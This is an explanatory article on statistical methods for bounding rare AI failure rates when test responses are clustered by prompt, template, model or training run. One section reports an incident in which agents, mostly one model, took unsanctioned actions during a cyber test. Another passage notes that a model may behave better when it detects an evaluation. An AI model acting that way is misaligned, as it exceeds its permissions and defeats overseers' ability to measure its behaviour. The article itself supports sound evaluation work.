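# Estimating rare AI failure rates from nested and correlated observations

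## Failure rates, independent trials and clusters

Testers estimate how often an AI model misbehaves by collecting many of its responses and counting the failures. The failure rate is the probability that a specified unit, such as a response, a conversation or a whole training run, shows a specified unwanted behaviour. For the most serious behaviours the count is often zero, and the tester then has to work out how high the failure rate could still be. The answer depends on both the number of responses and the number of separate sources they came from.

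A result of 0 failures in 10,000 responses can be strong or weak evidence of a low failure rate, depending on how many different prompts were tested. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of the prompts users might send and never fails on the rest, so that its failure rate over all responses is 1%. A tester who draws 10,000 different prompts at random will see about 100 failures, and seeing none is almost impossible. A tester who draws 200 prompts and asks each of them 50 times has a 13% chance of seeing no failures, because that is the chance that all 200 prompts miss the failing 1%, and repeating them adds no information. If the tester draws a single prompt and asks it 10,000 times, the chance of seeing no failures is 99%.

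The example is extreme, since most prompts that can cause a failure do so only some of the time, but the problem is general, and statistics has standard terms for it. Sampling error is the part of the gap between a sample's failure rate and the true failure rate that arises because the tester saw only some of the possible responses. Two observations are independent when learning the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of the other. Responses to the same prompt are usually not independent, because a failure on the first suggests that the prompt is prone to causing failures, so a failure on the next is more likely. Observations that share a cause in this way form a cluster. Observations are nested when clusters sit inside larger clusters, as when a tester samples several responses to each of many prompts from each of several training runs.

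More data reduces sampling error only at the level where it adds new units. Even if the tester with 200 prompts collected a million responses to each, the error from sampling only those 200 prompts would not shrink.

### The binomial model

The yardstick for everything else is the case in which all observations are independent. If each of n trials fails with the same probability p, and no trial affects another, the probability of exactly k failures is

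P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

This is the binomial model. It is exact if the tester draws a fresh prompt at random for every response, even if some prompts are more dangerous than others. Before anyone knows which prompt came up, each response has the same chance of failure (the average over all prompts), and the draws are independent. The model fails to hold when the tester reuses a prompt or uses prompts written as variations on one template.

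For zero failures, the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n because all n trials must pass, each with probability 1 − p. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this the false-certification probability, the chance that a model with true failure rate p has no failures in n trials. The table gives Kaur's values, along with the number of failure-free trials needed to bring this probability below 5%.

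| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials | Trials needed for under 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

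The 520 is the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed. A model that fails once in a thousand responses would therefore pass AdvBench without a single failure more than half the time. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to detect a 1% failure rate at the 5% standard, but none is large enough to detect a 0.1% rate. Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from a company laboratory, and its failure rates are assumed, not measured from any model, but the arithmetic is easy to check on a calculator.

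The 59.4% is the chance of a clean record given a failure rate of 0.1%. It is not the chance that a model with a clean record has that failure rate, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. From the record alone, the tester can compare candidate rates. Kaur considers a developer who claims to have halved a failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. A clean run of 520 trials is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so someone who gave the two rates even odds before the test should still give the higher one about a 44% chance after it. Shifting those odds by a factor of ten would take 4,602 clean trials, about 1.5 times the 2,995 needed to rule out the 0.1% rate on its own.

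### The rule of three and the exact bound

Testers usually want a single number that sums up a clean record, and they can get one from the false-certification formula. Setting the chance of a clean record to 5% gives (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that the data do not reject at the one-sided 5% level. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

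When n is large, the solution is very close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 2.996/n. This gives the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. The rule comes from medicine, where James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications, and advised using it for more than 30 patients. At n = 30 the rule gives 10%, against an exact 9.5%, and at n = 10 it gives 30%, against 25.9%. The difference is negligible for the sample sizes common in AI testing. Zero failures in 520 independent trials gives an exact upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, and zero in 2,100 gives 0.14%, or one in 701.

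If the 10,000 clean responses in the opening example came from 10,000 random prompts, the bound is 0.03%. If they came from 200 prompts, it lies between 0.03% and 1.5%. The higher figure is the bound for 200 independent trials, and it applies when each prompt either always fails or never does. Methods for clustered data place the bound within that range using an estimate of how closely responses to the same prompt resemble each other. If all 10,000 responses came from one prompt, the tester can say that this prompt fails less than 0.03% of the time. But the tester has only one trial of prompts in general, and one clean trial rules out only failure rates above 95%.

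The same reasoning extends to records with a few failures. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, has as its upper limit the failure rate at which a count as low as the observed one would be just improbable enough to reject that rate. Its lower limit is set the same way, using the probability of a count as high as the observed one. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses binomial probabilities rather than an approximation to them. One failure in 520 trials, instead of none, raises the one-sided upper bound from 0.57% to 0.91%. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful output on 4 of 328 test prompts. For the share of such prompts on which the model fails, Kaur computes an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, a ninefold range.

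The difference between one-sided and two-sided 95% limits causes confusion when testers compare reports. After n trials with no failures, the one-sided upper limit is about 3/n. A two-sided interval reserves 2.5% for each end, so its upper limit is about 3.7/n. Common statistical software returns the two-sided version by default, so for 0 failures in 520 trials it gives 0.71% instead of 0.57%. Both figures are correct for their type of limit, and a report should state which one it gives.

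### Why the usual error bar fails

Most published error bars on AI evaluations come from the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent observations is roughly normally distributed. The tester computes the observed failure share p̂ in n trials and its standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), and reports p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If there are no failures, p̂ and its standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 whether the tester ran 5 trials or 5 million. Taken literally, that interval means the model is certain never to fail.

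Medical statisticians have long known about this problem. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper in an emergency medicine journal, observed that the usual approximate methods do not work when a study records no adverse events, and that researchers then often gave no interval. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty from the spread of results across many resamples of the data, does not work either, because if the data are all zeros, every resample is too.

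With a few failures, the error bar has some width but is still wrong. For 520 trials, any count from one to three failures gives a lower limit below zero, which is impossible for a probability. For the 4 failures in 328 prompts from Claude 2's model card, the formula gives an interval of 0.03% to 2.4%, but the exact upper limit is much higher, at 3.09%. Safety claims depend on the upper limit, so understating it is dangerous.

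Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to measure how often each kind of interval contains the true rate. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 artificial datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. A 95% interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time. With 100 independent questions, the normal-approximation interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and it fell further short at the smaller sizes. The bootstrap interval also fell short. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to the stated level throughout. The Wilson interval is a modified normal approximation that uses the variance at each candidate rate instead of at the observed rate. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before the test. Clopper-Pearson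 intervals contained the true rate more often than stated but were wider, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval instead.

The small drop from 95% to 92.5% tells us little about rare failures, because the simulations spread the true rates over the whole range from 0 to 1. In the simulations that used a fixed rate instead, the most extreme value was 95% success, or one failure in twenty. For rarer failures, we can calculate the interval's coverage directly from the binomial distribution. An AI model with a 0.1% failure rate produces no failures in 100 trials 90.5% of the time, and each time the normal-approximation interval collapses to zero and misses the true rate. The nominal 95% interval can therefore contain the true rate at most 9.5% of the time. With 520 trials, the maximum is still only 41%.

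The advice against Clopper-Pearson also looks weaker when failures are rare. For 0 failures in 520 trials, the Wilson formula gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.52%, but a model with that failure rate would pass all 520 trials 6.7% of the time, which is more than the 5% a 95% bound should allow. The exact Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.57% meets the 5% limit. The Bayesian interval with a uniform prior gives almost the same bound. The Jeffreys prior, another standard default, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and lowers the bound to about 0.37%.

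*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about this disagreement among priors meant to be neutral, and argues for a prior that openly states what the analyst already knows. It adds that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when they are used in a further calculation, such as a decision about whether to go ahead. Bowyer and colleagues instead prefer uniform priors, so that the error bar reflects only the benchmark. The choice of prior moves the bound by a third when there are no failures, though it would hardly matter with hundreds. A tester who wants a number that does not depend on this choice is better off with the exact bound.

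### Where the concern with clusters comes from

Every figure so far assumes independent trials. Other fields learned what happens when that assumption is false well before AI testing. Survey researchers, for example, save money by interviewing ten people in one street instead of one person in each of ten towns. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the ten interviews from one street contain less information about the country. Researchers correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. The usual reference is Leslie Kish's textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965).

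Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, gives the example of a researcher who wants to know how fast maple leaves decay on a lake bottom under one metre of water. The researcher places eight mesh bags of leaves at one spot at that depth and measures how much organic matter each has lost after a month. The average is a fair estimate for that spot, but it gives no information about how the decay rate varies along the one-metre line. Suppose the researcher then puts eight more bags at one spot ten metres down and finds a statistically significant difference. The test shows that the two spots differ, but two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. In Hurlbert's terms, the locations are the experimental units and the bags are only measuring instruments, so treating the bags as units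 is pseudoreplication. He found it in 27% of 176 experimental studies published from 1960 onwards, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

Ten thousand responses to one prompt are like ten thousand bags placed at one spot. Hurlbert attributes the error to the combination of design and analysis, and the same applies here. Asking one prompt 10,000 times is a good way to measure how often that prompt causes a failure, and the tester makes a mistake only by presenting the result as a rate for prompts in general.

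Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that the worry about pseudoreplication grew out of misunderstandings about hypothesis testing, randomization and statistical independence. Hurlbert himself, returning to the subject twenty years later, accepted that some experiments without replicated treatments still permit valid tests. This dispute is mainly about how to test for the effect of a treatment, and it matters much less for a failure rate, because the 13% and the 99% in the opening example follow from multiplying probabilities.

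## Choosing the target rate and what counts as one observation

Hurlbert's leaf researcher measured one spot well but presented the result as a fact about a whole depth. Testers of AI models can avoid the same mistake by choosing a target rate before they count anything. The target rate is the exact failure rate a study claims to estimate, including its unit and population. "This model fails 0.1% of the time" doesn't state a target rate, because it doesn't specify whether the 0.1% refers to responses, conversations or prompts, or which ones.

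### Writing the claim as a sentence

The first step is to write the claim out in full, such as "When users ask the released version of model X for help with a crime, it complies in fewer than 1 in 1,000 responses." This sentence names a model, a unit (the response), an unwanted behaviour (complying) and a population (requests for help with a crime). The claim should also name the grader, which is the model or rule that labels each output as a failure or not. Kaur points out that a failure rate depends on the model and also on how the tester tries to provoke failures, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and how the tester samples responses. For example, a grader that flags borderline answers will produce a higher rate from the same responses than one that doesn't.

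The choice of population needs the most care, because zero failures on prompts from one source limit the failure rate for that source only. Limiting the rate in deployment requires a further assumption, since the failures might all come from requests that the test source almost never produces. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still be close to what real attackers send.

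### Fixed and sampled levels

The next step is to draw the levels of grouping above a single response. A response answers a prompt, and the prompt may be one of many variations on a template. The model that answered came from one training run, which started from a developer's base model. Drawn this way, the levels form a tree with developers at the top and responses at the bottom.

The tester then marks each level as fixed or sampled. A level is fixed if the claim covers only the members tested, and sampled if those members represent others that were not tested. A sampled level adds sampling error, but a fixed level does not, because the test includes every member the claim covers. The highest sampled level is normally the unit of replication, which is the level at which the test has independent repetitions for the claim.

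| Claim | Fixed levels | Sampled levels | Unit of replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| This prompt rarely makes this model fail | Everything above the response | Responses | Response |
| This released model rarely fails on prompts of this kind | Developer, base model, training run | Templates, prompts, responses | Template, or prompt if there are no templates |
| This fine-tuning method rarely produces a faulty model from this base model | Developer, base model | Training runs and everything below | Training run |
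| Models from any developer rarely fail in this way | None | All | Developer |

A claim about one released model needs many prompts but only one training run. All users will talk to the same model, so it doesn't matter what a second run would have produced. A claim about a training method needs many runs, because runs with different random seeds can produce models that behave differently. Suppose one run in ten produces a model with a serious fault. A tester who trains a single model and tries a million prompts on it has a 90% chance of training a sound one and finding nothing. To bring that chance below 5%, the tester needs 29 runs, each with enough prompts to expose any fault.

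*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats some levels of an evaluation as sampled (test items and prompt wordings) and others as fixed (the model and its temperature, which controls how much its responses vary). Fixing a level is right when the claim is only about the fixed choice. For example, a company that will use one particular grader in its product needs to know how that grader behaves, not how several graders behave on average.

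An interval can be too narrow when the test holds something fixed, such as the prompt wording, that the claim allows to vary. Messing simulated scores that varied with prompt wording, grader and temperature, and computed ordinary 95% intervals that ignored all three. The intervals contained the true value 42% of the time with few items and 7% of the time with many, because extra items narrowed the interval without moving it closer to the true value. Using three wordings raised coverage to about 55%, and adding three graders raised it to about 85%. These percentages don't carry over to rare failure rates because the simulated scores were ratings, but the reason for the low coverage still applies.

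### When clustering calls for an adjustment

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision to adjust should depend on how the researcher sampled the units and how the units came to receive the treatments under comparison. Many researchers instead check whether outcomes in the same group resemble each other, which the paper argues is the wrong test.

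A developer has a log of ten million conversations from 50,000 users, some of whom provoke far more failures than others, so conversations with the same user are correlated. If the developer draws 10,000 conversations at random from the whole log and finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is the usual 0.03%, despite this correlation. If the developer instead draws 200 users and reads 50 conversations from each, finding no failures supports only a weaker bound, although the correlation is the same.

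The developer also cannot tell from the data alone which case applies, because a file with 50 conversations from each of 200 users looks the same whether those users are the entire user base or a small sample of it. The developer needs a record of how it chose the users.

When a study compares treatments, its error bars must account for how the treatments were assigned. A developer who compares two training methods applies each method to a whole training run, so every response from a run shares the same method. The error bar on the difference between the methods must therefore treat runs as clusters, even if the prompts are a random sample.

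Abadie and colleagues also argue that an unnecessary adjustment can do harm. They used census data on 2.6 million people to estimate how much more people with some college education earn. The standard error was 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with clustering by state. Their own formula, which accounts for every state being in the data, gave 0.0035. A safety benchmark that covers every hazard category its claim refers to is similar because there are no unseen categories to allow for, even if failures are much more common in some categories than in others.

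The framework deals with average treatment effects in a finite population, and its formulas assume large samples, so it can't supply a bound for a test with no failures. But its argument about random samples is ordinary sampling theory and applies directly to a failure rate. An older approach assumes that a random process draws a new effect for each cluster, so researchers should cluster their standard errors even when they have a random sample of individuals. The two approaches suit different target rates. A random sample of September's log can be used to estimate September's failure rate with no adjustment for clustering, but an estimate for future months must allow for the chance that September's users were unusual.

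### Nested and crossed designs

Prompts written from templates are nested within them, since each prompt belongs to only one template. In a crossed design, every member of one level is paired with every member of another, as when a tester gives the same 200 prompts to five models. Each response then belongs to two clusters, one for its prompt and one for its model, and neither cluster contains the other.

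If every model gets the same prompts (a crossed design), even a large number of responses can provide little information about the average failure rate. Suppose 1% of prompts always cause a failure in all five models and the rest never do. Giving the same 200 random prompts to each model produces 1,000 responses, but the chance of seeing no failures is 13%, the same as when testing only one model. Giving each model its own 200 random prompts reduces that chance to 0.004%.

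More generally, with N prompts, M models and R responses to each combination, the variance of the average rate in a crossed design is

V_prompt/N + V_model/M + V_combination/(N × M) + V_response/(N × M × R).

The terms measure how much the rate varies between prompts, between models, across particular combinations of the two, and between repeated responses. Messing uses a longer version with terms for prompt wording and temperature. If each model gets its own prompts, the prompt term becomes V_prompt/(N × M). If the claim covers only the models in the test, the model term drops out.

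Crossing, which means testing every model on the same prompts, helps when the goal is to compare models. A prompt that tends to cause failures raises every model's failure count, so much of its effect cancels when the tester subtracts one model's rate from another's.

Crossed designs also produce large totals from few items. Messing had three AI graders label 141 items from AILuminate, a public AI safety benchmark, each a prompt and a model's response. Using five wordings of the grading instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats produced 50,760 labels for about $12. The labels are informative about the graders, whose disagreements over particular items accounted for 44% of the variance, but the sample for estimating how often models give unsafe responses is still 141 items.

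### Flagged prompts and failed responses

The count of 4 failures in 328 prompts from Claude 2's model card mixes two units, prompts and responses. According to Kaur, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. On 4 of the prompts, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed example of a refusal.

The exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% treats each prompt as one observation. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 2*, describes the company's internal red-teaming test as using a "large representative set of harmful prompts". If the 328 prompts came from that set, as seems likely, the interval applies only to harmful requests.

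Users receive responses, so a claim about deployment usually needs the rate per response. The published count isn't enough to calculate that rate, because the 4 is a number of prompts and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If a single harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the total is between 4 and 20, or 0.24% to 1.22% of the 1,640 responses. Even the exact total would not justify a binomial interval with 1,640 trials. The card notes that one flagged prompt affected the model in about half of its sampled responses, which is far above the average and a clear sign of clustering.

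The per-prompt figure also depends on how many responses the tester samples. A prompt that causes a failure 1% of the time has a 5% chance of producing at least one failure in five responses, and a 39% chance in fifty. Two developers can compare their shares of flagged prompts only if they sampled each prompt the same number of times.

### Failed rollouts and counted actions

Tests of AI agents raise a related problem because one rollout, meaning one complete attempt at a task, can contain several failures. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cyber test of seven models with 122 rollouts. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 of the rollouts.

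With the rollout as the unit, the failure rate is 10 in 122, or 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 rollouts gives 0.156, a valid estimate of the average number of actions per rollout. It is not a failure rate, because each trial in a binomial count can fail only once, while a rollout can contain any number of actions. If each of the 10 rollouts had contained 20 actions, there would have been 200 "failures" in 122 trials. The uncertainty of the average depends on how unevenly the actions fall across rollouts. AISI wrote that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and traced most of them to a single line of activity by one agent.

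The 8.2% figure pools very different models. Two of the 19 actions came from one rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the remaining nine rollouts must also be from Mythos 5.

| Model | Rollouts | Rollouts with an unsanctioned action | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 14.9% |
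| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The pooled rate would probably have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often. It is a rate for that mix of models, tested with open internet access and with the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. Some later rollouts also used material that earlier ones had left behind, so even the rollouts were not fully independent, and the intervals are probably too narrow.

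### Campaigns as single trials

In adaptive red-teaming, each attempt depends on the earlier ones by design. The tester, a person or a program, reads each answer before choosing the next probe, drops approaches that fail and refines those that seem promising. Kaur counts 100 probes sent this way by an expert as one trial, because the probes are neither independent nor drawn from the same distribution. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

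Counting the probes as trials can make a clean result look far stronger than it is. The natural target here is the chance that a whole campaign finds a failure. At 95% confidence, one clean campaign rules out only values above 95%, and five independent clean campaigns rule out values above 45%. If 100 clean probes were treated as 100 independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3% at the same confidence level.

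A single campaign can nevertheless be good evidence about a model if it usually finds a failure in dangerous models and rarely finds one in acceptable models. Suppose it finds a failure in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean responses to favor a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by the same factor. But if the campaign finds a failure in 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, five clean campaigns in a row shift the odds by a factor of only 7.6.

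Kaur chose these success rates for illustration. To estimate the first rate for a real campaign, a developer has to run the same campaign against a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. The rate for acceptable models is even harder to estimate, because the developer first needs models it is confident are acceptable. If the model under test behaves better when it detects an evaluation, a clean campaign is weaker evidence than these rates imply.

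## Computing the effective sample size

In the opening example, 10,000 responses to 200 prompts contained no failures, which put the upper bound on the failure rate between 0.03% and 1.5%. Where the bound falls in that range depends on the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations the 10,000 responses are worth. The tester can calculate it from the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between responses to the same prompt.

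### The variance of a mean of correlated responses

Suppose a tester has k clusters of m responses each, or n = k × m responses in total, and scores each response 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If the failure rate is p, each score has a variance of p(1 − p). The intraclass correlation ρ is the correlation between two scores from the same cluster, so their covariance is ρp(1 − p). Scores from different clusters are independent, so their covariance is zero.

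The variance of a sum equals the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. A cluster of m responses has m variances and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of its number of failures is

m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρp(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Adding up k clusters multiplies this by k, and turning the count into a rate divides it by n². The observed failure rate p̂ therefore has the variance

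Var(p̂) = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance for n independent responses, so 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves the same formula for repeated answers to a single question and confirms it by simulation. Error bars widen by the square root of the design effect. Anglin (2026) notes in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that a design effect of 1.5 makes them about 22% wider.

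The table shows the design effect for 10,000 responses, with the effective sample size in brackets.

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 (10,000) | 1 (10,000) | 1 (10,000) |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.09 (9,174) | 1.9 (5,263) | 5.5 (1,818) |
| 25 | 400 | 1.24 (8,065) | 3.4 (2,941) | 13 (769) |
| 50 | 200 | 1.49 (6,711) | 5.9 (1,695) | 25.5 (392) |
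| 1,000 | 10 | 11 (910) | 101 (99) | 501 (20) |

Even a small correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* reports on a survey of Australian general practice with clusters of 100 encounters. The correlation for psychological problems was only 0.059, but the design effect was 6.8, so each 100 encounters gave about as much information as 15 independent ones.

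### The ceiling on what one cluster is worth

A cluster of m responses is equivalent to m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones, a number that rises toward a limit of 1/ρ as m grows. With ρ = 0.1, ten responses to a prompt are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, fifty to 8.5 and a thousand to 9.9.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, inverts the formula to show that matching n₀ independent responses takes n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ) responses from one cluster. With ρ = 0.1, matching five takes 9 responses, matching nine takes 81, and no number is enough to match ten. In Lee's example, people prefer one of two models 55% of the time, and detecting that preference reliably takes about 1,051 independent judgments. If all the judgments formed one cluster with a correlation of just 0.001, the effective sample size could never exceed 1,000, so the comparison could never reach the required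 precision.

The same limit appears in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which considers questions whose chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, making ρ equal to 1/3. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it six times cuts it by five ninths. The reduction can never exceed two thirds, because repeated answers to one question are worth at most three independent answers.

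### Unequal clusters and two levels of nesting

If cluster sizes differ moderately, replacing m with the average size is usually accurate enough. The exact formula uses the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n, which is the average size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen response. Large clusters count for more in this average because they contain more responses. *Sample Size Calculations for Partially Clustered Trials* makes the same point for medical trials, where the design effect depends on the share of observations in clusters of each size.

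Using the average cluster size can greatly overstate the effective sample size when one cluster dominates. Suppose a tester samples 99 prompts ten times each and one prompt 1,010 times, for 2,000 responses. The average is 20 responses per prompt, which with ρ = 0.1 gives a design effect of 2.9 and an effective sample size of 690. The exact formula, which accounts for the unequal cluster sizes, gives a design effect of 52.4 and an effective sample size of 38. Discarding 1,000 of the responses to the heavily sampled prompt would raise the effective sample size to 526. The tester can do about as well without discarding anything by calculating each prompt's failure rate and weighting all 100 rates equally. But equal weighting changes the rate being estimated if the cluster sizes are meaningful, for example if they reflect how common each request is in real use.

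Templates add a second level of nesting. Let ρ_prompt be the correlation between two responses to the same prompt, and ρ_template the correlation between responses to different prompts from the same template. If a template has b prompts with m responses each, every response shares its prompt with m − 1 others and shares only its template with m(b − 1) more. Counting pairs as before gives a design effect of

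1 + (m − 1)ρ_prompt + m(b − 1)ρ_template.

Suppose the 200 prompts in the opening example came from 20 templates with ten prompts each, and the correlation is 0.1 between responses to the same prompt and 0.02 between responses to different prompts from the same template. The design effect is 1 + 4.9 + 9.0 = 14.9, so the 10,000 responses have an effective sample size of 671. Ignoring the templates would give 1,695. Even with unlimited prompts from the same 20 templates, the effective sample size could not exceed 20/0.02, or 1,000.

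The tester can also treat each template as one cluster of 500 responses and use the average correlation over all pairs within it, which is 0.028 here. This gives the same design effect of 14.9. For more complicated designs, simulation is often easier than algebra, and *A simple and effective method for simulating nested exchangeable correlated binary data* describes how to generate pass-or-fail data with two levels of nesting.

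### What ρ means for a rare failure

For pass-or-fail data, ρ has a concrete meaning. Let q be the chance that a second response in a cluster fails, given that the first one did. The chance that both fail is then pq. Subtracting p², the chance if they were independent, gives a covariance of p(q − p). Dividing by the variance p(1 − p) gives

ρ = (q − p)/(1 − p).

When p is small, ρ is almost equal to q. So for a rare failure, the tester needs to know how often a prompt that has produced one failure will produce another.

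The next table compares four imaginary models, all with a failure rate of 0.1%, tested on 200 prompts with 50 responses each.

| Source of the failures | q | ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 0.1% of the time | 0.1% | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 prompt in 100 fails 10% of the time | 10% | 0.099 | about 1,700 |
| 1 prompt in 500 fails half the time | 50% | 0.4995 | about 390 |
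| 1 prompt in 1,000 always fails | 100% | 1 | 200 |

The effective sample size describes the variance of the estimate, and Kaur warns that putting it into the binomial formula gives only an approximation. The model in the second row has a 14% chance of passing all 10,000 trials. The binomial formula gives 18% with the effective sample size of 1,700 and less than 0.01% with the full 10,000. Using the effective sample size removes most of the error here, but an exact bound requires a model of how failure rates vary between prompts.

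### Estimating ρ from repeated responses

Suppose a tester collects five responses to each of 20 prompts and sees six failures. Each failed response shares its prompt with four other responses.

| Prompt | Failures in 5 responses | Companions of those failures | Companions that also failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| The other 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 24 | 12 |

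The estimated failure rate is 6/100, or 0.06. The estimate of q is the share of companions that also failed, 12/24, or 0.5. The formula then gives ρ = (0.5 − 0.06)/(1 − 0.06) = 0.47. With five responses per prompt, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.47 = 2.9, so the 100 responses give about as much information as 35 independent ones.

Many researchers use analysis of variance instead, as Anglin does. This approach relies on the fact that ρ is also the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, a definition that *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* sets out. The tester computes the between-prompt mean square, which is m times the sum of squared differences between each prompt's failure rate and the overall rate, divided by k − 1. The within-prompt mean square is the sum of squared differences between each score and its prompt's rate, divided by k(m −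 1). In the example they are 0.171 and 0.030. The estimate of ρ is

(between − within)/[between + (m − 1) × within],

or 0.48. The small gap between 0.48 and 0.47 comes from dividing by k − 1 instead of k.

Both estimates depend almost entirely on prompt A. If it had failed once instead of four times, no companion would have failed and the estimate of ρ would have been slightly below zero. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* warns that estimates of ρ are often very imprecise, especially with few clusters. When clusters are few, Anglin also multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the 95% cut-off of the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. This reduces it by about 1% with 200 clusters, 25% with ten and 50% with five.

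Pooling groups with different failure rates can inflate the estimated design effect. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, compared prompts in different languages. In one comparison, the design effect was 3.83 when estimated within each group of prompts and 5.35 when the groups were pooled. The pooled estimate was higher because it counted the difference between the groups as variation between prompts.

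### Zero failures and borrowed values

If no failures are observed, there are no companions to check, and the estimate of q is 0/0. Analysis of variance also gives 0/0 for ρ because both mean squares are zero. A record with no failures is compatible with any value of ρ, so the tester has to assume a value or take one from other data. The most cautious assumption is ρ = 1, which counts each cluster as a single observation.

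A tester can start estimating ρ after a single failure by collecting, say, 100 fresh responses to each prompt that failed. The share of fresh responses that fail, weighting each prompt by its number of original failures, estimates q. The estimate still depends on the prompts that originally failed, which may be few.

It is risky to measure ρ on a common failure, such as rude replies, and reuse it for a rare one, because the two can have very different correlations. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* lists within-hospital correlations for many pregnancy complications. Severe hypertension, found in 18.3% of cases, had a correlation of 0.334, while uterine rupture, found in 0.3%, had a correlation of 0.005. Frequency isn't the only influence on the correlation, because a group of other complications with a combined rate of 17.2% had a correlation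 of only 0.103.

The pattern partly follows from arithmetic. Let C be the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the clusters' failure rates divided by their mean. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* lists C as an alternative to ρ, and ρ = C² × p/(1 − p). If C stays at 1, ρ is 0.25 for a 20% failure rate and 0.001 for a 0.1% rate.

But C may not stay the same. If one prompt in 1,000 always triggers a rare failure, C is about 32 and ρ is 1. Suppose a tester measures ρ = 0.05 on rude replies and uses that value for a rare failure whose true ρ is 0.5. With 50 responses to each of 200 prompts, the tester would calculate an effective sample size of about 2,900, but the correct value is about 392.

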